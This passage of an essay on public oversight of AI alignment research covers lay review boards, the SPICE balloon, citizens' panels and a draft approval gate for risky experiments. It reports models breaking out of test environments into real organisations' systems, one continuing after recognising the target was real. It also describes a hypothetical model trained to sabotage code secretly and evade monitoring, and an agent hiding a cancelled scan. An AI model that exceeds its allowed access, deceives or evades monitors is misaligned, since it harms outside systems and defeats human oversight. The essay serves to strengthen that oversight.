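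The case shows that intelligent people without training in a science can learn enough about it to set sensible conditions, if they have four months and access to both sides. It also counts against the fear that lay reviewers will forbid whatever frightens them. It is weaker evidence that the board judged independently. According to Cambridge Day, the supporters had the more polished arguments. A relationship with friendly researchers can also inform a board or make it more lenient. Nobody convened a second board to see whether it would reach the same verdict.

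The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, so some of the extra precautions were probably unnecessary. The board could not have known that, and its conditions were a small burden compared with the harm that serious scientists thought possible. The city found the board useful enough to revive in 1980, when companies wanted to manufacture with recombinant DNA (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, mostly because of its universities, but strict local rules evidently did not prevent it.

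### Permanent seats on safety and ethics committees

A temporary board takes a lot of work to set up, and most risky experiments never reach a city council. The Cambridge ordinance therefore also required each institution's own safety committee to include at least one community representative and someone from the technical staff. The NIH soon adopted a similar rule nationwide.

Under the NIH guidelines in force in 2026, an institution that receives NIH money for recombinant DNA research needs an institutional biosafety committee of at least five people. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. These members don't have to be laypeople; a local public health official would qualify. Since June 2025, the NIH has required institutions to publish their committees' meeting minutes.

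Research ethics boards, known in the United States as institutional review boards, protect people who take part in studies. The Common Rule, the regulation that covers most federally funded research on human beings, requires each board to have at least five members. At least one must have mainly non-scientific concerns, and at least one must have no other connection to the institution, either personally or through close family. The same person can fill both roles. A full meeting cannot approve a study unless a non-scientist is present, but it can do so without the unaffiliated member. Approval takes a majority of those present, so a single lay member can be outvoted every time.

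The evidence on what these members contribute is thin and not very encouraging. For a 2003 paper, Sohini Sengupta and Bernard Lo interviewed 32 unaffiliated and non-scientist members of ethics boards. Many valued the work, but many also said scientists on the board had treated them with little respect. Charles Lidz and colleagues studied meetings at American medical centres and found in 2012 that community members took a smaller part in the discussion than other members.

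In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred biosafety committees for their minutes. Many could not supply useful ones, and some seemed to meet rarely. The 2025 publication rule should make such neglect easier to spot.

Counting remarks may understate a lay member's influence. A researcher who knows that a non-scientist will read her consent form has a reason to write it clearly from the start, and that effect doesn't appear in the minutes. But nobody seems to have measured it, so it is a poor basis for claiming that one lay seat is enough.

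Neither kind of committee would review most alignment experiments. Testing an AI agent on an imitation network involves no recombinant DNA and usually no human participants, and a company that funds its own research mostly falls outside the Common Rule. Under the Common Rule, boards also must not count the long-range effects of applying new knowledge among a study's risks. A board could therefore approve an experiment that was harmless in itself, even if it brought a dangerous technology closer. British researchers faced this problem with a balloon experiment.

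### The SPICE balloon

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a British project on whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Its one outdoor experiment would have used a tethered balloon to hold up a hose a kilometre above the ground. According to *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, a pump would have sent up a few dozen litres of water, which would have evaporated before reaching the ground. The universities' ethics committees approved the test on condition that it was safe and legal.

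The main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, had already awarded the money when it grew uneasy about the wider questions. It decided that the balloon must first pass a stage gate, a point at which a project has to satisfy a review panel before it may go on. Companies use stage gates to stop products that are unlikely to sell. Richard Owen, an environmental scientist, adapted the idea and wrote five criteria, which Stelzer (2020), in *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering*, quotes in full:

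- The test is safe, and the team has identified the main risks and reduced them to an acceptable level.
- The test complies with the relevant regulations.
- The team will explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly enough to support a balanced public discussion.
- The team has described future applications and their effects, and will review them as new information arrives.
- The team has ways to find out what the public and interested groups think of those applications.

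Phil Macnaghten, a sociologist, chaired the panel. The other members were an atmospheric scientist, an aerospace engineer, an environmental campaigner and Brian Wynne, who had studied the Cumbrian sheep farmers. The panel had no lay member. Nick Pidgeon, a psychologist who had run small discussion groups about the project, conveyed the public's views to the panel.

The panel interviewed the scientists on 15 June 2011. It found that they had met the first two criteria but needed to do more on the other three, and gave a verdict of "pass pending". *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective*, a study based on interviews with people who were there, describes the trouble this phrase caused. The panel had agreed that failing one criterion meant failing altogether, which created some pressure to avoid the word "fail". One member thought the scientists then heard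 "we've passed" and assumed that only paperwork remained. The project's leader, Matthew Watson, wrote the next day that the team had passed, pending some further effort. In September the universities announced that the test would take place within months.

Newspapers had begun to raise concerns by then, and an international coalition of campaign groups wrote to the British government to object. The funder postponed the test so that the team could consult more people, and the panel never met again.

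Watson cancelled the experiment in May 2012. According to Scientific American's *Canceled*, he gave two main reasons. The first was that no agreed rules governed such experiments, so he thought the trial would be "somewhat premature", although he found it hard to imagine a more environmentally harmless one. The second was that an adviser to the workshop where SPICE began had applied, with project engineer Hugh Hunt, for a patent on a similar delivery system. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* reports that nobody accused them of wrongdoing, but some of the team feared the patent would look like a financial motive. Hunt also said the team had "had enough of waiting". The test was supposed to inform computer models during a fixed grant, so any further postponement would in effect have been a cancellation, as Watson (2012) pointed out in a blog post.

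The process therefore did not reject the balloon. It left the scientists without an answer until the experiment was no longer worth doing.

Jack Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten were more hopeful. In a 2013 paper they used the case to develop a framework for "responsible innovation", in which researchers think ahead about consequences, question their own assumptions, listen to outsiders and change course in response. Owen and Macnaghten were not neutral judges of the stage gate, because they had designed and chaired it. But the scientist whose experiment it delayed was also fairly positive. In *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research*, Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo (2013) call the effort "ultimately worthwhile", despite some discomfort.

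They also interviewed 29 campaigners, scientists and others about the balloon. Most thought the test itself posed no direct danger to the environment but still deserved more debate. One person explained that "it was being done for a reason, and the reason is risky".

Stelzer draws the opposite lesson. He thinks that opening an immature technology to public debate can set back both the research and its evaluation, and he would return that evaluation to experts who analyse the ethical issues and make recommendations. He also suggests that the extra consultation led to the campaigners' petition. That is doubtful, because the campaigners wrote within two weeks of the universities' announcement and newspapers had already covered the story. His broader worry is more plausible, because three of the five criteria concerned communication, future uses and public opinion, and a determined opponent can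 always say that a team has not consulted enough.

Harvard researchers ran into similar trouble with the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. They wanted a steerable balloon to release about 100 grams of chalk-like dust 20 kilometres up and fly back through the plume to measure how it spread. In 2019 Harvard set up an advisory committee of outside specialists, whose original members all worked in the United States. The team planned a first flight over northern Sweden in 2021 that would only test equipment. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people of the region, objected that nobody had consulted them. The committee recommended waiting until the researchers had consulted them, and the Swedish company that was to launch the balloon withdrew. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without a flight.

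The SCoPEx committee lasted for years and the SPICE panel met once, but neither had the power to give an approval that other people would respect. In Cambridge, an elected council turned the board's advice into law, so researchers knew what they had to do and could proceed. It helped that the risk was local, because the council could speak for the people near the laboratory. No city council can speak for everyone under the stratosphere, or for everyone whose computers are on the internet.

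### Which alignment experiments might need permission

Most alignment research needs no such review. A student who studies the inner workings of a small model, or asks a chatbot a thousand awkward questions, endangers nobody. Cambridge let its less hazardous experiments continue during the moratorium, and an alignment gate could similarly cover a short list:

- Deliberately building a misaligned model, if it is capable enough to do real damage outside the laboratory.
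- Giving an AI agent access to live systems, such as the open internet, real accounts or a working company network.
- Testing whether a model can escape from its environment, copy itself or disable the software that monitors it.
- Letting AI agents change how other models are trained without a person approving each change.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. Their study would probably not have needed a vote, because those models could do little harm if they leaked. The case for a vote would be stronger if the same study used a much more capable model and gave it a set of hacking tools.

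The best case for reviewing risky research comes from a company's own disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into imitation computer systems. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that supplied the test environment. Three models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

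These were tests of capability, but alignment researchers use the same kind of set-up to see how agents behave when nobody seems to be watching. All three models had been told that everything around them was a simulation, which innocently explains at least part of what they did. But Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. Anthropic, judging its own work, considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It said it was arranging for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to review the evidence.

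Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic checked led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. No panel could examine that many runs individually, so it would have to approve a type of experiment and the environment it runs in. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic found it in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

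A panel that only read documents would have missed the fault, because Anthropic and its contractor both believed the environment was sealed and would have said so in good faith. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. To be useful, a panel has to ask for the results of that advance check before it votes. A lay member could have raised the issue by asking whether anyone had tried to get out.

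### A draft stage gate for one experiment

Suppose a laboratory wants to train a capable model to secretly sabotage computer code. It would then let the model work for a week as a programmer on an imitation company network, to see whether the laboratory's monitoring catches it. The result would be valuable because companies already rely on similar monitoring, but the model could escape or someone could steal it.

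| Criterion | Evidence the team must supply | Ground for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Need | A comparison with safer designs, such as a weaker model or a shorter run | A safer design would answer most of the question |
| Containment | A report by independent testers who tried to reach the internet from inside the network, and a repeat of their test on the day the run starts | The testers found a way out, or nobody independent tried |
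| Ability to stop | A rehearsal in which staff plant some bad behaviour, and the monitors notice it and shut the agent down | The monitors missed it, or took longer than the agreed limit |
| Custody | A list of everyone who can copy the model, and a date for deleting it | The list is open-ended, or there is no date |
| Repair | A named person with the authority and money to warn and compensate anyone the experiment harms | Nobody accepts responsibility |

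The panel would have seven voting members. Three would be members of the public, drawn by lot from a standing pool so that they need to learn the basics only once. Two would be security specialists with no tie to the laboratory. One would run a computer system that an AI agent that escaped control might damage, such as a hospital's. The chair would have investigated accidents in another industry. An alignment researcher from a different organisation would answer questions but not vote.

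The two security specialists and the systems manager would first have to agree unanimously that the team had met the criteria on containment, stopping and custody. The whole panel would then vote on whether the knowledge is worth the remaining risk, and approval would take five votes out of seven. Three of the seven are lay members, so no experiment could pass without the support of at least one of them. This gives the lay members much more power than a single non-scientist has on an ethics board, and it applies to the question they are best placed to judge. They might have to vote without seeing some details that would help an attacker, a difficulty common to all hazardous research.

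The SPICE panel's experience suggests two further rules. A panel should answer only "yes", "no" or "not yet", and an experiment should not start on a "not yet". A "not yet" should also come with a list of the missing evidence and a date for the panel's next meeting. The criteria leave out general public opinion because a team can never prove that it has consulted enough. The public can fairly ask whether anyone should build secretly disobedient models at all, but that question belongs in a decision about the whole line of research, before a team has spent a year preparing.

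An approval would cover repeat runs of the same experiment. If the team wanted to use a stronger model or a new tool, it would have to apply again.

### What the delay would cost

While a useful safety experiment waits for approval, companies go on using methods that it might have shown to be faulty. A rough calculation with invented numbers helps show when the wait is worthwhile. Suppose a laboratory submits 20 dangerous experiments a year to an outside vote, and each waits three weeks, for a total of 60 weeks of delay a year. If one in 100 of the experiments would otherwise have harmed outsiders, and the vote prevents half of those accidents, then over ten years it prevents one accident on average and causes 600 weeks of delay.

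That might be worthwhile if the accident would have shut down a hospital's computers, but not if it would have exposed a few old passwords. Now suppose the laboratory also has to submit 1,000 routine experiments, each with a one in 100,000 chance of harming outsiders. Preventing one accident in that group would take 600,000 weeks of delay. Almost nothing would justify that, so the length of the list of experiments that must be submitted matters more than the details of the procedure.

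These figures count all delay as waste, although a team can analyse other data or improve its monitoring while it waits. Still, AI models go out of date within months, so a review as long as the Cambridge board's would often finish after the model in question was obsolete, much as the SPICE team ran out of time.

An outside vote could also do harm if it covered the wrong work. If it applied only to work labelled as alignment research, a team would need permission to study a dangerous behaviour, while a product team could give a more powerful agent the same access without asking anyone. Stilgoe and colleagues noticed a similar gap in climate research. An American experiment on cloud formation was clearly relevant to geoengineering but was not labelled as such, and it escaped some of the attention that SPICE attracted. Review should depend on what the system can do and what it can reach, whatever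 the purpose of the work.

A company could give outsiders this vote voluntarily, but it could also withdraw it if a competitor released a better model. A funder can make outside approval a condition of its grants, as the British research council did, but this would not affect research that companies pay for themselves. Only a law could cover everyone, and it could perhaps be added to laws that require outside audits. Cambridge took seven months to pass such a law, which applied only to laboratories in the city.

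## Citizens' panels on the values that alignment research builds in

One official chose all nine members of the Cambridge board, so the board's fairness depended on that official's fairness. A citizens' panel instead chooses its members mostly by lottery. Governments have used such panels for contentious subjects such as abortion in Ireland and climate policy in France. Since 2022, AI companies have borrowed parts of the method, but usually not the time-consuming ones.

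### How a panel works

Suppose researchers are studying how chatbots answer medical questions. They have to decide which answers to count as harmful, and they ask a citizens' panel to help.

The laboratory, or whoever else will act on the panel's verdict, first writes the question. Forty people could settle a specific question in a few weekends, such as "When a parent asks about a drug dose, which kinds of answer should researchers count as harmful?" A question as broad as "Should medical chatbots be safe?" would get a useless answer. The wording can also decide the result in advance. If the laboratory asked only how often the chatbot should refuse, the panel would have no obvious place to say that refusals can also do harm. A careful organiser shows the draft to the laboratory's critics and lets the panel amend it.

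The organisers then choose the members, usually in two stages. They write to thousands of random addresses, then draw the panel from the people who reply, using quotas to make it resemble the population. Climate Assembly UK, which committees of the House of Commons set up in 2019, wrote to 30,000 households. Fewer than 2,000 people volunteered, and a computer picked 110 of them. The organisers set quotas for age, education and similar traits. They also set one for how worried people were about climate change, because people who volunteer for a panel tend to care more about its subject than those who don't. A panel on alignment could do the same for worry about AI. Organisers also usually pay members, so that people who can't afford to give up a weekend unpaid can take part.

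Panel members may know little about the subject, so whoever writes their briefing has a lot of influence. People with opposing views should check the briefing before the panel sees it. In Brussels, about 65 residents are discussing digital technology in a citizens' assembly in autumn 2026. A group of outside specialists monitors the quality of the content and the process, as Hannaert (2026) explains in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*.

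Members then question witnesses. For a panel on drug doses, these might be a pharmacist, an engineer from the company, a parent, and someone who answers calls at a poisons helpline. The panel should be able to call witnesses the organisers left out, because otherwise the organisers largely determine what it can learn.

The witnesses leave before the members deliberate. Members talk in small groups, each with a facilitator who draws out the quiet people and restrains the talkative ones. The members then write a verdict and explain their reasons. A good verdict also records how many members supported each point and what the rest thought. Researchers can use the minority's view as a second definition of harm and check whether their results still hold under it.

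Finally, the body that commissioned the panel replies in public, by a date fixed beforehand, saying which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others. It should promise only what it can deliver. President Macron told the French climate convention that he would pass on its proposals "without filter". In 2020 he immediately rejected three of the 149, and the government later weakened others. The convention's members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

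### The Danish consensus conference

The classic panel on science and technology is the consensus conference, first held in 1987 by the Danish Board of Technology, a body created by parliament. Richard Sclove described the procedure in *Town Meetings on Technology* (1996). The Board advertised for volunteers in newspapers and selected about 15 who varied in age, education, occupation and region, rather than drawing them by lot. The panel spent two weekends learning the subject and writing its own questions, and it had a say in which experts would answer them. At a four-day public meeting, the members cross-examined the experts and then withdrew to write a report that all of them could accept. The experts could correct only plain errors of fact in the report.

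The reports were only advice, though parliament sometimes took it. Sclove credits the conferences of the late 1980s with influencing laws that limited employers' and insurers' use of genetic information, and a ban on irradiating any food except dry spices. Parliament also left genetically modified animals out of the government's first biotechnology research programme. This last result matters most for alignment, because lay people had helped decide which research the state would fund. Nobody can say how much of this parliament would have done anyway. Parliament had created the Board, so the reports had a natural audience among lawmakers, but that support depended on politics. The government withdrew the Board's funding in 2011, and it carried on as a private foundation.

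Requiring consensus makes members look for common ground, but it can also hide disagreement. If a laboratory wanted to know what failure rate people would tolerate, it would learn more from the spread of forty separate answers than from one figure that nobody strongly objected to.

### Why the size of a panel matters

Fifteen people can talk round one table, but a larger panel is much less likely to leave a minority out. If a group makes up a share s of the population, the chance that a randomly drawn panel of n people includes none of its members is:

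(1 − s)ⁿ

If a panel is selected at random, the chance that it includes no one from a group that makes up 10% of the population is 28% for a panel of 12 and 1.5% for a panel of 40. A lone member of a minority may also find it hard to speak up. The chance that the group has at most one seat is 66% on the panel of 12 and 8% on the panel of 40.

Quotas solve this problem for any group that the organisers think of and can identify. They help little with groups such as people who have had a psychotic episode, who might have a great deal to say about flattering chatbots but cannot be identified from an address list.

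Even with quotas, a small panel is also not a reliable opinion poll. Suppose that 55% of the public would favour a stricter definition of harm after deliberating. A random panel of 40 would still have about a one in five chance of producing a majority against it. A laboratory should therefore give little weight to a vote of 21 to 19 and pay more attention to the reasons on each side.

### What AI companies have tried

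Most company exercises have involved a thousand people or more, and little or no discussion.

The most thorough account is Huang, Liao and colleagues' *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to guide technology. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles, or "constitution". In 2023 the team asked 1,002 American adults to help write one. Quotas made the group resemble the US population in age, sex, income and geography, but the survey company could not supply a quota for race. The team excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots that included them had gone badly.

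Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals, leaving 275 statements. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. An AI agent with access to email could now do so, and a panel held today would have to discuss whether it should.

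The software sorted participants into two groups with different opinions. It then scored each statement by multiplying together the proportions of the two groups likely to agree with it. A statement supported by 90% of each group would score 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. One supported by 98% of one group and 60% of the other would score only 0.59, even though most people liked it. The team kept statements that scored at least 0.723 because this cutoff gave it 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution contained.

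*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. Suppose 10% of the people in each group are disabled, and all of them oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement would score 0.81 and go into the constitution. In a deliberating panel, one disabled member could at least explain the objection to the others.

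In practice, the public's constitution served disabled people fairly well. The two constitutions shared only about half their ideas, and the public's put more weight on accessibility, objectivity and balance. The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. This result is encouraging, but with only one model per constitution and one test of bias, it is weak evidence that public input generally makes models better.

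Anthropic adopted very little of the result. Its model card for Claude 3, released in 2024, listed one principle added from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. The company published a new constitution in January 2026. A small internal team wrote it with help from the model and a few outside experts, according to *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* by Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies. She points out that Anthropic can reach far more people than took part in the experiment, since in 2025 it used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a week. These users answered questions about how they used AI and what they hoped for, but they were not asked to decide anything.

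OpenAI began with a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which in 2023 chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to build a way of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could do. The programme did lead OpenAI to set up a small team for this kind of work.

In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge examples of its models' behaviour (*Collective alignment*, 2025). A third of them lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on contentious subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave reasons. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers by the Model Spec, its published rules for its models. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed most often over political content, sexual or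 graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the rules than it seems. Participants never saw the rules, and the model that applied them had learned from human preferences, so it may have favoured popular answers where the rules were vague. OpenAI acknowledges both points.

Researchers and a second AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They considered dangers that participants had not weighed, such as whether a looser rule would make mass political manipulation easier. Such dangers are a legitimate reason to overrule people who have seen only a few examples. A properly briefed panel could have considered the same danger, and might then have withdrawn the request or disagreed with the company for better reasons.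 OpenAI did not take the final wording back to the participants. Even so, *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such exercises as part of how the company keeps people in control of its models' behaviour.

Meta's Community Forums come closest to a real panel. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which helped run them, has participants answer a questionnaire, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts, and answer the questionnaire again. The first forum, in 2022, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Two more, in 2023 and 2024, had over 1,000 participants each and dealt with generative AI, including what chatbots should disclose to users and how long companies should keep users' data. The method shows how opinions change with information and argument, but it does not produce a decision that a company has to respond to.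 Landemore praises the forums as proof that deliberation works on a large scale, though she names no rule that Meta changed because of them.

### Rules for models, and rules for research

All these companies asked how a model should behave, but none asked what alignment researchers should study or how much evidence they should demand before saying that a model behaves as the public wants.

The Anthropic experiment shows why the omission matters. One of the public's principles was that a model should avoid giving information without high confidence that it is true. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed this or any other principle. Eight months later, *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that researchers had still not investigated whether such models follow particular principles. Although the public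 had helped write the principles, research on whether a model followed them had to compete with the field's other priorities.

Researchers also made every decision about evidence. They chose the tests, had raters make 500 comparisons between each pair of models, and decided which differences were large enough to report. Specialists were the right people to do most of this. But if a company wanted to tell the public that its model follows the public's constitution, someone would have to decide how many lapses in a thousand are compatible with that claim, and the 1,002 participants had as much right to decide that as anyone.

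One exercise approached a research question. In 2023, Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project introduced "alignment assemblies", which TIME's *Audrey Tang* describes as online forums where citizens discuss the uses and regulation of AI. The non-profit's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* announced that the first would deal with risks and evaluations, asking what people wanted to know about AI's effects and how to test models with those questions in mind. With OpenAI as their partner, the organisers surveyed a representative group of about a thousand Americans and held a smaller round-table discussion. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang summarised the main finding as a wish for good governance and for OpenAI to be more accountable to its users. That finding doesn't tell researchers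 what to test, and OpenAI does not seem to have named any evaluation that it added or changed as a result.

The same non-profit now runs Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations in which people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI and vote on one another's answers. It publishes the data. Researchers could use this data to choose which problems to study, but no company has to act on it.

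Governments have not filled the gap either. In November 2026, about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries finished a three-month panel on democratic resilience and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, AI was one of many subjects, along with media literacy and crisis preparation. The Commission said they would inform its work.

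Companies may prefer questions about behaviour because anyone can choose the better of two chatbot answers in a minute. Questions about evidence take longer to explain, but lay people can still answer them if researchers put them in terms of consequences they can picture.

### A question that a panel could answer

Many companies now use one AI system to monitor what an AI agent is doing and alert a person if something looks wrong. A more sensitive monitor catches more bad behaviour but also interrupts more harmless work. To judge whether a new monitor is better than an old one, researchers need some idea of how many false alarms are worth one extra catch.

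Suppose an agent carries out 100,000 tasks a month in a hospital's booking system. In ten of them it does something harmful, such as cancelling a patient's scan and hiding the fact. Each false alarm takes up five minutes of a staff member's time. The figures are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Monitor setting | Harmful acts caught, out of 10 | False alarms a month | Extra staff time for each extra catch |
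|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 100 | – |
| Medium | 8 | 1,000 | 37.5 hours |
| High | 9 | 10,000 | 750 hours |

Moving from low to medium adds 900 false alarms and catches two more harmful acts. That is 450 false alarms, or about a week of one person's work, for each extra catch. Moving from medium to high adds 9,000 false alarms, or about twenty weeks' work, and catches one more.

Researchers can produce this table, but their training gives them no basis for choosing a row. The panel's question could be: "How many hours of staff time is it worth spending to prevent one more cancelled scan?" Members would hear from a patient whose scan went missing, a booking clerk, a hospital manager who would have to take the hours from other work, and an engineer who could explain what the monitor misses. If they settled on about 100 hours, the medium setting would be right. In practical terms, the panel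 would be weighing the harm of a mistaken release against the harm of delay, without needing to see a formula.

The answer would be useful beyond one hospital's settings. Researchers often compare monitors at a fixed, conventional false-alarm rate, such as 1%, but one monitor may be better at that rate and another at a stricter or looser one. With the panel's figure, a team could compare them at the point that people care about. It could also check whether the members' disagreements affect which monitor is better. If the same monitor is better at 50 hours and at 500, the team can publish its result without settling which figure is right.

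The panel's judgement does not depend on how often agents misbehave, which nobody knows accurately. Researchers would estimate that rate separately and redo the table when they learned more. But the judgement would depend on the harm, so researchers should ask again before applying the figure to a different kind of failure. A panel that would spend 100 hours to save a scan might spend only one to prevent a double booking.

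Wording could also sway the result, since "catches eight out of ten" sounds better than "misses two out of ten". The organisers could give half the tables one version and half the other, and treat the answer with caution if the two halves disagreed.

### Who should set the pace

In 2026 several people proposed much larger roles for citizens. The most ambitious plan, a global citizens' assembly on AI, goes back to Landemore, Sorota and Tang's *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Others took up the idea. Patel and Wilson reported in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025) that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, with climate as its first subject.

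Landemore now thinks an assembly alone might come too late. She proposes starting with a consultation through ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots, whose makers could put the same question to hundreds of millions of people in a week. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, and national assemblies and a final global assembly would revise it as time allowed.

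She admits that the first stage has problems. Chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity, and the companies under discussion would own the models that summarised the users' answers. She cites an investigation by The Economist which found that models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries surveyed. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations improved them. But those constitutions also did a great deal of harm before anyone corrected them. Collecting a huge number of answers also doesn't correct a biased sample. In 1936 the Literary Digest, an American magazine, collected more than two million postal ballots and still predicted the wrong winner of the presidential election.

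Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, apply the idea to the more specific problem of how fast companies should make their most powerful models more capable. They wrote soon after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed that the industry should control its pace. Each company fears that if it slows down, a rival will race ahead, and the American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other. Landemore and Tang compare this to the stag hunt from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay at their posts will settle for the hare.

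Suppose, for example, that a company values a shared slowdown at 10, racing at 6 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. It should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. If the companies trust each other enough, they can therefore both slow down without being forced to. Landemore and Tang want independent evaluators to check that companies keep their word, and a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to act as a witness that all sides can believe.

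The argument fails if a company prefers racing ahead to a shared slowdown. If the company assigned a payoff of 12 to racing while its rival slowed down, it would do better to race whatever it expected the rival to do, and no assurance would change its mind. Landemore and Tang think that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone. People who think the danger is small, or that the lead would be permanent, will disagree. An assembly might persuade some of them, but it can't simply assume that the companies have the preferences that would make the game a stag hunt.

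Even so, the proposal comes closer to alignment research than anything the companies have tried. Landemore and Tang object that the evaluators would judge companies against risk thresholds the companies had set themselves. An assembly that set those thresholds would decide how much evidence of safety to require, and researchers would have to produce it.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are good at saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and at reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly. It considers them badly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident, which requires speed, expertise and sometimes secrecy. In an emergency, officials should act within limits that an assembly has already set. On this view, a global assembly could say in advance which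 test results should trigger a slowdown, and later review whether evaluators gave warning when they should have, but it should not vote on whether a particular model is too dangerous.

No government or company seems to have taken up the global assembly. It would need money and a way to choose participants by lottery in countries whose governments may not want their citizens to take part.

### A council with a budget behind it

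*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a smaller scheme that would have more leverage, in which 100 randomly chosen Americans would serve on a council for two years after three months of training. The council would choose three constitutions for AI models from texts submitted by companies, research organisations, and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Companies could ignore the result, but the federal government would buy only models trained on one of the three. This would give the council the kind of leverage that residents had over the Model Cities programme.

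Frazier, a law scholar, proposes that the council select constitutions rather than write them, which makes the job manageable but favours organisations that can afford to draft a good text. Industry experts would help compile the training materials, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, would vet them. Some members of the public would distrust both groups. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set safeguards for AI. An advisory group that included critics of the companies could reduce this distrust.

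A further weakness is that a model trained on a constitution may not follow it. Frazier thinks that constitutions work very well, and has the government's testers check how the resulting models perform. But the testers would need a standard, and somebody would have to decide how many violations should lead a company to lose its contract. After three months of training, the council would be better prepared to help with that decision than almost any other group of lay people, and Frazier could add it to the council's duties without changing much else.

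### The Citizens' Track

The proposal that has advanced furthest, a Citizens' Track on AI governance, is also the least specific. A group of researchers and campaigners launched it alongside the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, MLex reports in *AI rules need public input to avoid legitimacy crisis* (2026). The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The group wants local assemblies around the world to discuss AI, and a global deliberation to carry the results into the UN's meetings. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, warns that without public involvement, efforts to govern AI will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash.

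So far, the people designing the Citizens' Track on AI are mostly professionals, which is normal at this stage. A meeting in Geneva that worked on the track drew 70 people from civil society, 24 academics, 19 government representatives and 17 people from industry, among others, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch*. The organisers have since held workshops to develop a toolkit that any community could use to run its own assembly, according to the track's website.

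Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* explains that the track's proponents hope to connect it to the next UN dialogue and to an AI summit in Geneva in 2027. In November 2026 the UN dialogue's new co-chairs were still planning the next dialogue, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggested that they use the UN's scientific panel as a guide. The co-chairs' summary of the first dialogue supports "multistakeholder engagement", but that phrase usually refers to organisations, and the UN could satisfy it without inviting anyone chosen by lot.

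The track's stated goals are about how communities use and govern AI and do not mention the research agenda. A local assembly could still consider a research question. For example, patients and staff at one hospital could discuss the question about false alarms without waiting for the UN.

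## Outside checks on results and safety claims

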